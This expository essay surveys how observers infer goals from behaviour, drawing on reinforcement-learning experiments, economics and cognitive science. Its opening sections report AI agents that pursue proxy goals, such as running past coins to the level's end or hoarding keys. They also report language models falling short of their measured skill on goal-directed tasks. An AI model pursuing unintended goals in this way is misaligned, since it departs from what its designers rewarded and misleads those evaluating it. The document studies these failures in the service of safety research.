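The best-known experiments on this problem are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). *Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses one of these experiments to explain the idea.

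In the video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels and always put the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but often skipped the coin.

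Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels produced an agent that went for it much more reliably. This suggests that reaching a moved coin was not too hard for a network of this design, although it doesn't prove that the original agent could recognize one.

The agent's goal might also have been to reach the end wall, rather than to get the coin or move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Their program has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall, so someone who had inferred the goal from those estimates would have predicted the wrong behavior.

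Mazes gave similar results. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was moved. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs. Langosco and colleagues left out the runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, because those runs couldn't show which object it was pursuing. Training had never separated color from shape, so neither choice was a mistake.

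In the keys-and-chests task, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying. That behavior could come from wanting keys, but it also shows a failure to tell a key from a picture of one.

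Langosco and colleagues also tried to separate the two kinds of failure by calculation, using the method from *Agents and Devices*. They generated one set of paths that ran straight to a goal's old position after the goal had moved, and another set that wandered at random until they happened to meet a memorized route. The method gave the first set a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent and the second about 0.07. They built these clean cases for the test, and they warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to get a low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they don't formally define what counts as low.

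### How rare the revealing levels can be

Two percent of levels was enough in CoinRun, but some tasks need more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three similar tasks and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from zero to 10 percent. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10 percent in the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests tasks, and about 1 percent in a third task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish.

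Some of the test levels were impossible to solve, so a low score alone could not show that an agent had the wrong goal. The scores of agents trained only on distinguishing levels showed roughly the best score to expect. Agents that scored lower still did well on the proxy goal, as expected if they were skilled but pursuing a different goal.

They also tested training methods that favor levels with high *regret*, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret on that level, so these methods select more levels like it. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, with only 1 percent of the original levels distinguishing, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese.

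The methods had more trouble with keys and chests. Their ordinary version estimated the best possible score for a level from the agent's highest score on it. This estimate was unreliable because an agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, and one method did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best possible score exactly, the same method worked at every nonzero share of levels they tried, down to 1 in 100,000. Judging what is possible from an agent's past performance can therefore hide that the agent has the wrong goal.

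### Would the system adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects on the world. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A method that considers only what a system actually does could miss this difference between a rock and an agent.

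In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares, and there is a 90 percent chance that the cheese is on the right. The mouse reaches the side it heads for 75 percent of the time and slips to the other side 25 percent of the time, so it gets the cheese 70 percent of the time if it heads right and 30 percent if it heads left.

Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the opposite side 75 percent of the time. Once it has learned this, a mouse that wants cheese or just likes the right-hand square should head left, while a mouse with a fixed habit will keep heading right. If the ice stays as it was and the cheese is usually on the left instead, only the mouse that wants cheese should change direction. An observer can use the change in the ice to learn whether the mouse is pursuing some outcome, but she has to move the cheese to find out which one.

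The criterion applies only if the system is aware of the change, so Kenton and colleagues suggest letting the mouse learn about it over repeated trials. This leaves open how much learning to allow. If someone connects a thermostat to a device that cools instead of heating, the thermostat will keep switching as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of reinforcement learning, because a trained policy is usually frozen and won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

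Whether retraining should count depends on what one wants to predict. If the rules of tic-tac-toe change and a programmer recomputes the lookup table, the new table will win. This gives an observer reason to expect the programmer's future tables to win too, but it doesn't help her predict what the old table will do in its next game. If she attributed this adaptation to the old table, she could no longer distinguish it from the minimax player. Similarly, retraining the CoinRun agent with moved coins shows what the training process can produce, but the existing agent still runs past the coins.

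For predicting what a finished system will do, it makes more sense to count only the adaptation that the system can make by itself, from what it perceives, remembers or reads. Some networks with fixed parameters can adapt in this way. For example, a language model can read that the controls of a game have changed and choose different moves.

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm needs a causal model that marks certain variables as "mechanisms", such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can describe essentially the same mouse with or without these variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. MacDermott and colleagues also consider the algorithm theoretical rather than practical. The informal test of changing the ice and watching the mouse doesn't depend on the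 algorithm, though.

### Can anyone measure skill without assuming a goal?

One could object that all this is circular. Skill is always skill at something, so an observer who wants to know whether an agent can reach a coin seems to need an agent that is trying to reach it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the related point that agents that set their own targets may choose bad ones because they lack the skill to judge which targets are within reach. A mouse might ignore the cheese because it wrongly believes the way is blocked.

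The objection holds for failures but is much weaker for successes. If a system does something reliably, it can do it, whatever its reason. An observer can therefore look for the relevant skill in situations where the rival goals require the same actions. The CoinRun agent got past enemies and obstacles on its way to the end of the level, and it would have needed the same skills, such as jumping, to reach most of the coins. Its success shows that it had these skills, whether or not it wanted coins.

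Perception is harder to check in this way. The agent never needed to notice the coin separately from the end of the level during training, and Langosco and colleagues allow that it might not recognize a coin elsewhere. The critic's estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was visible, which would happen if the critic saw coins but ignored them, or if it had never learned to see them. The difference may not matter for predicting what the frozen agent does next, but it does matter for predicting whether improving the agent's vision would change its behavior.

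Everitt and colleagues check this more directly by comparing a language model's result with what its separately measured skills should allow. Every model measured each block fewer times when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. They found that the larger task's greater length didn't explain the drop.

Results differed when models had to choose a way to arrange blocks into two towers and then build them, with random actions and irrelevant Wikipedia text interfering. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built about as well as their skills allowed, so they scored very high on goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but they only matched the other models on the larger task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

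Everitt and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash got better at building a tall tower when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Neither instruction gave the model any information about measuring blocks, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measured skill allowed.

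These skill tests still assume that a model tries reasonably hard at the short tasks. If it doesn't, its measured skill will be too low and its goal-directedness score too high, so a low score is still evidence that it isn't using all its ability. The score can also be too low if a model doesn't understand how the short tasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four main tasks they needed a reminder that their first idea might not be the best one. The score also covers only the goal stated in the prompt, and a model that developers have trained to keep its answers short may be pursuing brevity instead.

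*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* accepts that this approach could in theory separate having a goal from being able to reach it. Its example of a system with no ability is a stone that craves cheese. The stone's actual result, its best possible result and the result of random choice are all the same, so Everitt and colleagues' formula gives 0/0. An undefined result seems right, since nothing the stone does could reveal its goal.

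Another way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill is to make the system more skilled. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a better model of its environment should make fewer mistakes from incompetence, but may pursue a wrong goal more effectively. If a mouse with a better map reaches the cheese more often, it was probably lost before, but if it reaches the empty corner more often, the corner was probably its goal.

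### Agents that follow several cues

An agent may also follow several cues with different strengths rather than pursue a single goal. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than this estimate. It seems to have had a weak tendency to go for coins, which its stronger tendency to go right usually outweighed.

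The goal an observer attributes to an agent can also depend on where the observer puts the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept a maze's walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and tried 122 positions for the cheese. Some agents reached the cheese in one part of the maze but not in another, and agents with better training reached it in more places. An observer who tested only one position could have concluded either that the agent wanted the cheese or that it wanted the corner, depending on the position.

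Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured such mixtures directly. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each pair. Training had never required the agents to choose between two objects.

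They gave each object a score and assumed that an agent chooses between objects in the soft-optimal way. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. About 90 percent of these predictions were correct. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though few of them fitted a simple goal like "find red crosses". Agents trained on one object and then another remained attracted to features of the first, including those the second lacked.

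Brown and Young could also predict much of this from the training history. They treated an object's value as a sum of weights for its color and shape, and simulated how training would change the weights. A model fitted only to agents trained on one object also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. But they tested only one network design and trained each agent only once. Their agents were usually influenced more by shape than color, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent mostly followed color. Agents in another maze may therefore not follow the same cue.

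A weak cue is easy to miss if a stronger one always points the other way, but an observer can find it by making the options equal in every other respect. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in a grid, their language model picked it up in only 17 percent of runs. When they gave the model two equally short paths to the goal and put a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67 percent of runs.

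## The economists' precedent: preferences that should survive a change of policy

Economists had to predict behavior in new situations long before anyone trained an agent in a maze. When a government plans a new tax or subsidy, economists have records of what people did under the old rules and must predict what the same people will do under the new ones. They can extend a pattern found in the records, or they can work out what people want and calculate what would best serve those wants under the new rules.

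### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, large statistical models of national economies forecast the next few quarters well, and economists also used them to compare long-term government policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the success of the forecasts was no evidence that the comparisons were right. The models' equations linked, for example, household spending to income. Economists estimated the coefficients from past data and assumed that they would stay the same whatever the government did. But the coefficients reflect people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect to happen. If people know that the government has changed its policy, they make new plans, which the old coefficients may not describe.

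Lucas wrote that little of this was new. Trygve Haavelmo had made the general point in 1944 with the example of a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can learn exactly how its top speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal, but that relation may no longer hold once any working part of the car changes. Jacob Marschak, whom Lucas credits, applied the idea to taxes in 1953. A firm that has always faced the same tax rate can find its most profitable output from its own records. If the rate is about to change, the firm also needs to know how its costs and its customers' demand depend on how much it produces.

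The error can be large. Suppose a household has 40 years left to live, earns and pays no interest, and wants to spend the same amount every year. It would spread a one-off $1,000 tax rebate over those years, spending an extra $25 in each. An economist who has seen many such rebates fits the rule that households spend 2.5 percent of any extra income in the year they receive it. The government then announces that it will pay $1,000 every year from now on. The rule predicts $25 of extra spending in the first year, but the household will spend the whole $1,000, because 40 payments spread over 40 years come to $1,000 a year.

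More data on rebates would only make the economist more confident in the 2.5 percent figure. She could improve the rule by adding 1/40 of every earlier payment, but the revised rule would predict $50 in the second year and $75 in the third, and would reach $1,000 only in the fortieth. Lucas works through a similar case in which the forecast eventually approaches the truth. He also shows that if the payments grow every year, the error may never disappear.

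The household's goal stays the same throughout, and only its income and its beliefs about future income change. If the government paid $1,000 every year without announcing it, and the household thought each payment was a one-off, it would spend about $25 more in the first year and $51 more in the second, much as the improved rule predicts. Predicting the household's spending therefore requires knowing its beliefs about future income as well as its goal. Lucas accepts this, saying that people's responses become predictable only when they and the observer share a view of what the government will do. He has little hope of predicting responses to improvised or deceptive policies.

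The rebates alone also don't reveal the goal. A household that just likes saving, and saves 97.5 percent of any extra money it receives, would spend the same $25 in the year of each rebate. To tell the two households apart, the economist would have to see how they respond to an announcement of permanent payments, or at least what they do with the rebate in later years.

In one of Lucas's examples, firms can deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their taxes. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such tax credits by assuming that firms expected them to be permanent. But firms that know a credit will soon end have an extra reason to buy equipment now. Lucas supposes that the credit is usually off for about five years and then on for one, that capital costs firms 14 percent a year, and that equipment loses 15 percent of its value a year. Introducing the credit would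 then raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts. He says the ratio would probably be smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

He applies the same reasoning to inflation. Suppose firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm partly mistakes the general rise for higher demand for its own product. If they expect inflation of 2 percent, the records will show higher output in years when it reaches 4 percent. The gain disappears once firms expect 4 percent, so a government would be wrong to conclude from these records that it could raise output permanently by keeping inflation at that level.

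### Models of preferences

Economists who took the critique seriously tried to estimate parameters that would stay fixed when government policy changed people's constraints, such as prices and incomes. They used *structural models*, which describe people's preferences, their constraints, and how they form expectations. In the terms used so far, a structural model is a goal attribution that includes beliefs and a planner.

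The usual alternative is a *reduced-form* analysis, which estimates the effect of an existing program statistically, for instance by comparing people inside and outside it. It usually doesn't explain why people respond to the program. Todd and Wolpin (2023) explain in *The Best of Both Worlds* that this approach needs fewer assumptions but generally can't predict the effect of a program that nobody has tried.

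Economists often revise a structural model until it fits their data, so some have also tested such models on data not used to build them.

### Predicting the ridership of a new railway

Daniel McFadden ran one of the earliest tests of this kind. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that planners in 1970 mostly used gravity models, which predict traffic between two areas from their sizes and the travel time between them. These models could predict little about what would happen if a city introduced a new kind of transport. McFadden instead modeled individual travelers' choices between driving, sharing a car and taking a bus.

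In his approach, a traveler is a soft-optimal agent (with β = 1) who gives each option a value that depends on features such as its cost and waiting time. If driving has a value of −1 for one commuter and the bus has a value of −2, she will drive 73 percent of the time. Now suppose a train is planned, and her preferences over its cost, speed and distance from her home give it a value of −2.2. Even if no one has ever seen her take a train, the soft-optimal formula predicts that she will drive 60 percent of the time, take the bus 22 percent and take the train 18 percent.

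The San Francisco area was then building BART, a rail system. McFadden's team surveyed travelers before it opened, forecast how they would get to work, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

| Way of getting to work | McFadden's forecast (%) | Actual share (%) | Forecast minus actual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3 | 6.2 | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9 | 12.2 | +2.7 |
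| Carpool | 22.9 | 21.7 | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8 | 59.9 | −4.1 |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of trips to work. *BART's First Five Years* (1979), a study of the system's effects, also found that ridership was lower than widely predicted.

The forecast for BART was partly lucky, since the same model missed the share of lone drivers by about four percentage points and of bus riders by nearly three. McFadden says his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to a station and therefore underestimated how much access by car or bus mattered. The official forecast was also easy to beat. McFadden describes it as a loose use of gravity models plus some boosterism, so beating it doesn't show that his model would have beaten the best possible forecast that didn't use preferences.

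The formula also assumes that the train will replace the same fraction of the commuter's car trips as of her bus trips. Past choices among cars and buses could not fully test this assumption. If she sees the train as a better kind of bus, it should replace a larger fraction of her bus trips. This kind of error would make a forecast too high for buses and too low for lone drivers. The San Francisco forecast was wrong in both of these ways, though McFadden doesn't give this as the reason.

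### Predicting the effect of a school subsidy

A stricter test came from PROGRESA, a program the Mexican government began in 1997 that paid poor rural families if their children attended at least 85 percent of school days. The monthly payment rose from 70 pesos for a child in third grade to 255 pesos for a girl in ninth. At first the government included 320 of 506 villages, chosen at random, and left out the other 186.

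Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, asked whether they could have predicted the effect without observing any family that received the money. They used data from villages outside the program, and from villages in the program before payments began. In their model, parents decide each year whether to try for another child and whether each of their children goes to school, works or stays home. The parents care about consumption, how many children they have and how much schooling those children get, among other things.

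No family in these data had received a payment for schooling, so there were no past responses to such payments to extrapolate from. But children's wages differed, and a child in school gives up a wage. If parents care only about how much money each choice brings in, paying them 200 pesos for attendance affects the choice between school and work as much as cutting the child's wage by 200 pesos. Todd and Wolpin used these wage differences to estimate how much income parents would give up for schooling, then added the subsidy to the model and solved it again.

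The working paper gives the following attendance rates for 1998. The first column is for villages outside the program, and the other two are for villages inside it.

| Children | Actual, no subsidy (%) | Forecast with subsidy (%) | Actual with subsidy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 66.5 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 72.5 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| Girls aged 13–15 behind in school, past grade 6 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 51.5 |
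| Boys aged 13–15 behind in school, past grade 6 | 57.1 | 66.7 | 58.3 |

For all children aged 12 to 15, the forecasts are within a point of the actual figures. For those who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, the forecasts are seven or eight points too high, but these groups contained only 66 girls and 96 boys.

The forecasts look worse as predictions of how much the subsidy would change attendance. The experimental estimates of the gain range from 8 to 12 percentage points for girls and from 3 to 7 for boys, depending on the comparison used. The model's forecasts of attendance with the subsidy are about 11 or 12 points higher than its forecasts without it, for both girls and boys. For boys, a guess of no effect would have been closer to two of the experiment's three estimates. The model also underestimated how many children would attend without the subsidy (by 3.7 points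 for boys in the villages outside the program), and this error largely canceled its overestimate of the effect. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that the forecast was better for girls than for boys.

Other researchers had already estimated the program's effects, so the results were use-novel rather than unknown, whereas McFadden made his forecast before the trains ran. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), the journal version of the study, also leaves out data from after the program began. The study has an advantage over the BART test because villages were assigned at random. The two groups of families should differ only by chance, so a large enough error must come from the model. Galiani and Pantano recommend using some of the variation from such experiments to estimate a model and the rest to test it.

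A structural model can also predict the effects of untried subsidies. Todd and Wolpin estimate that the original program would eventually give girls an extra 0.54 years of schooling. A version that paid nothing before sixth grade and 43 percent more from then on would cost slightly less per family and add 0.68 years. Giving families 5,000 pesos a year without requiring attendance would cost about nine times as much as the original program and add only 0.12 years. The experiment tested neither alternative, so the model's success with the original subsidy supports these forecasts only if families would act on the same preferences in all three cases.

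### Comparisons with models that leave out preferences

Neither test shows how well a good direct behavior model would have done. Todd and Wolpin mention two earlier studies that made this comparison. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise used earlier data to predict how older workers would respond to a retirement bonus their firm offered in 1982. A structural model predicted the response better than a standard statistical one. Keane and Wolpin used the early careers of young men to forecast their later jobs. Their structural model forecast white-collar employment better than a non-structural model did, but it forecast blue-collar employment worse.

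*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), by Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, compares how well standard economic models and machine-learning algorithms predict choices about risk. The predictions are of a person's *certainty equivalent* for a gamble, which is the sure amount of money the person values exactly as much as the gamble. The algorithms predicted better when the training and test data came from the same domain, meaning a particular group of people and set of gambles, but the economic models predicted better when the test data came from a different domain.

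Suppose someone values a 50 percent chance of $100 at $40. An economic model might assume that the utility of x dollars is x raised to some power. That power must then be about 0.76, and the model predicts that the person will value a 20 percent chance of $100 at about $12. An algorithm that averages similar past cases, and whose only data are 50 percent gambles for $100, will still predict about $40. The $12 prediction may also be wrong, since people often overvalue small chances, but the economic model at least implies that a smaller chance is worth less. However, it will fit the original gambles less well than the algorithm if people's choices don't follow its formula.

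### How often do the old patterns break?

Lucas showed that fitted patterns can fail when government policy changes, but not that they usually do. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found "virtually no evidence" that supported the critique empirically. They also report many studies that found evidence against it using tests of *super exogeneity*, which check whether an equation's coefficients stay the same when the process that generates its inputs changes. In their worked example, British demand for money, the coefficients stayed the same.

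Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied these tests to a simulated economy and found that they could not detect the critique's relevance in samples as small as those economists usually have. The lack of evidence for the critique is therefore weaker evidence against it than it looks. Economists still can't assume that a direct model will fail whenever a government changes its policy, because people may not notice the change or may be slow to adjust.

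Preferences may also change. One of Lucas's basic parameters depends partly on how readily people put off work from one year to the next, and he expected it to be reasonably stable only among economies at a similar level of development. The school subsidy could have persuaded parents that schooling matters more than they had thought. A model with fixed preferences would then have underestimated the subsidy's effect, even with the right wages and payments. McFadden also reports that people's perceptions depend on context, and that travelers respond more to parking charges than to the wear on their cars.

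Even if preferences are stable, economists need further assumptions to estimate them. Todd and Wolpin say in their later review that researchers choose mathematical forms and error distributions partly because these make computation easier. In the Mexican study, Todd and Wolpin assumed that families outside the program did not expect to join it later. They also assumed that a peso of subsidy affects parents' choices just as a peso of a child's wages does, which data from families without the subsidy could not test. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago also modeled the program, but used data from families who received the money and allowed the two kinds of income to have different effects. Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, agrees with Wolpin that working without economic theory is needlessly limiting, but warns that theory has serious limits too.

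A large program may also change constraints that the model treats as fixed. If many children leave work for school, employers may have to pay those who still work more. When Todd and Wolpin assumed that child wages would rise by 25 percent, the predicted gain in schooling fell by 15 percent for girls and 31 percent for boys.

Economists' experience supports using preferences to predict how people will respond to a change when the model describes how the change alters their constraints, they understand the change, and their preferences stay the same. An economist can ask families beforehand whether they expect a subsidy to last, but she usually finds out only afterwards whether it has changed what they want for their children.

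## Goal-based models against direct models of behavior

Economists mostly have to test their models on whatever changes governments or firms make. Psychologists and roboticists can compare models in simulated mazes and on simulated roads, where they control what changes and how much data each model gets.

### Inferring a goal, then planning again

The goal-based models in these comparisons mostly use *Bayesian inverse planning*, or a close relative of it. Planning goes from a goal to actions, and inverse planning goes from actions back to a goal. The observer lists the candidate goals and gives each a starting probability. For each goal, a planner works out how likely every action would be if the agent had that goal. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the goals that made the observed actions likely:

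P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer divides the results by their total to make them add up to 1. To predict behavior in a new layout, she runs the planner again for each goal and averages its answers, giving more weight to the more probable goals:

P(new action | actions) = Σ P(new action | goal, new layout) × P(goal | actions)

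Here Σ means the sum over all the candidate goals.

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of the bottom row of a three-by-three grid. Cheese is in the top left corner and seeds are in the top right, and an observer thinks the mouse is equally likely to want either. She assumes that each step reduces the mouse's utility by one unit and that the mouse is soft-optimal with β = 1. Stepping away from the food it wants makes the mouse's trip two steps longer than stepping toward it, so the mouse is e² (about 7.4) times less likely to step away. The mouse goes up and then left.

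| Goal | Probability of going up | Probability of then going left | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.206 |
| Seeds | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.028 |

The step up is on a shortest path to both foods, so it doesn't favor either goal. The step left favors the cheese by 7.4 to 1, which raises the probability that the cheese is the goal from 0.5 to 0.88.

The observer then swaps the two foods, returns the mouse to its starting square and puts a wall directly above it, so the mouse must first go left or right. The cheese is now three steps away if it goes right and five if it goes left. The planner gives going right a probability of 0.88 if the mouse wants cheese and 0.12 if it wants seeds. Weighted by her probabilities for the two goals, also 0.88 for cheese and 0.12 for seeds, the probability of going right is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79. She should expect the mouse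 to go right, although she has never seen it do so. A direct behavior model fitted only to the mouse's two earlier moves would have no basis for this prediction.

### How people judge where something is heading

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They showed adults animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes and asked what each alien was heading for. They then compared the answers with three goal-based models. In the first, the alien has a single fixed goal. In the second, the goal can change along the way, and in the third, the alien can make a stop on the way to its final goal. They also compared the answers with a simple cue-based rule that the alien is probably heading for whatever it most recently moved toward.

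The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect match. Baker and colleagues used cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fitting, so that models with more adjustable parts had no unfair advantage.

| Question | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Goal with a possible stop | Latest movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it heading now? | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
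| Where was it heading earlier? | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Which path will it take from a new start? | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

On the first question, the cue did almost as well as the best goal-based model, because most paths led fairly directly to one object. The two differed when an alien walked around a wall with a gap in it. Its latest steps fitted objects A and B equally well, but people thought A nearly twice as likely, since an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. The cue rated A and B about equal because it doesn't take earlier steps into account.

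For the last question, participants watched an alien reach its destination up to four times, sometimes with a detour through the same square. The more detours they saw, the more they expected another one from a new starting point. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct path, so its predictions were unrelated to theirs. A goal-based model can therefore fail badly if its list of possible goals is too short.

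This was not a hard test for direct models. Baker and colleagues had to extend the cue before it could predict whole paths, and they didn't try a rule such as "it passes through the squares it always passes through", which would probably have done well. The maze also stayed the same, although *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had applied the method to mazes whose constraints changed. The experimenters drew the behavior themselves, as with the infants' jumping circle, so the results are evidence only about the observers.

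### Infants and machines on the same scenes

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned several of the infant experiments into a test that machines can also take. In each episode, the observer watches eight short videos of a simple shape moving around a grid, and then a test video with an expected or an unexpected ending. One task is a version of Woodward's swap, in which the shape always goes to the same one of two objects, and then the objects change places. A machine passes if its prediction error is larger for the unexpected ending, so guessing would score 50 percent. The machine trains only on videos of simpler scenes with expected endings, and it has to combine what it learned from them.

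Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, gave six of these tasks to 11-month-olds and to three neural networks. Two networks had learned to imitate the shape's next move, and one had learned to predict the next frame of the video. On new videos like their training videos, the imitating networks' error was about 0.8 percent of the maximum possible, but they did much worse on the test scenes. After the objects swapped places, the infants looked longer when the shape went to the other object. One network predicted that the shape would return to the old location, and the other two made no clear prediction.

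The infants showed reliable surprise in only two of the six tasks, the swap and one in which a shape kept taking its old detour after the obstacles had changed. They showed none when a shape fetched a key that it no longer needed, perhaps because they had never used such a key. Stojnić and colleagues also calculated that the networks matched the infants less well than a baseline that always predicted no surprise. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because such a baseline will do well whenever the infants' reactions are weak.

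*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) applies inverse planning to the same benchmark. Over the eight videos, the model learns which objects a shape prefers and how efficiently it moves. It excludes unreachable objects from the possible goals. It counts an ending as surprising if the shape's apparent goal or efficiency differs from the model's predictions, or if no goal explains the movement well.

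Direct predictors improved as well. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold) tested a video transformer, a newer type of network, and found that it matched infants more closely than earlier networks did. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduced IRENE, a network that represents each scene as a set of objects and the spatial relations between them. The table shows how often each model gave the unexpected ending a higher surprise score.

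| Task | Inverse planning (%) | Best of the three early networks (%) | Video transformer (%) | IRENE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the same object after it moves | 99.7 | 48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| A new shape may have other preferences | 99.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Chooses another object if it can't reach its favorite | 99.7 | 81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Moves efficiently | 96.0 | 88.8 | 77.1 | 94.7 |
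| Uses a key only when it needs one | 98.5 | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 |

The networks' progress was uneven. The video transformer learned that a shape has a favorite object but not that a different shape may have a different one. IRENE was much better at telling shapes apart, but it was no better than guessing when the favorite object moved. In some of the simpler subtasks, though, networks did slightly better than inverse planning.

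Bortoletto and colleagues declined, with some reason, to compare IRENE with the inverse-planning model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model a planner, the rules of the grid and the exact position of everything in it. They also tuned the part that turns surprise into a judgment on artificial episodes that resembled the test. Exact positions can't explain the inverse-planning model's whole lead, because IRENE got them too, from data files that accompany the videos. But much of the lead must come from the built-in assumption that shapes plan routes to objects they prefer, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also credit. The benchmark shows how useful that assumption is when it is true and the training data are narrow, but leaves open whether a network trained on broader data would also succeed.

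### Merging in front of another driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) varied both the amount of data and the accuracy of the assumed planner. In their simulation, two trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead of a robot car. The robot car does best by merging into the left lane in front of a simulated human driver, who will slow down to make room. This driver is a program, so the researchers knew exactly how it made decisions.

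The goal-based model assumed that the driver cares about things such as making progress, keeping to a lane and avoiding other cars, and it learned from data how much each mattered. The direct model was a neural network that predicted the driver's moves from the recent past and the robot's plan. Both models started with records of the driver alone on the road.

The robot that used the goal-based model merged in front of the driver without any further data. The model included the driver's wish to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would react. The network's training data had no examples of the driver reacting to another car, so it predicted almost no reaction, and the robot that used it let the driver pass first.

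Swamy and colleagues then trained the network on records of the driver near a car moving at constant speed, but this didn't help. Letting the robot collect its own data didn't help either, because it never tried to merge in front of the driver, so its data had no examples of the driver making room. The network matched the goal-based model only after they added data from a robot that already followed the best plan, and it needed roughly ten times as much data.

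In that experiment, the driver planned exactly as the goal-based model assumed. Swamy and colleagues then tested drivers that didn't plan that way. These drivers had blind spots, looked only one step ahead, stopped in panic when a car came close behind, or aggressively tried to stay in front of the robot. The goal-based model still did better at first. The network caught up in most cases but never overtook the goal-based model.

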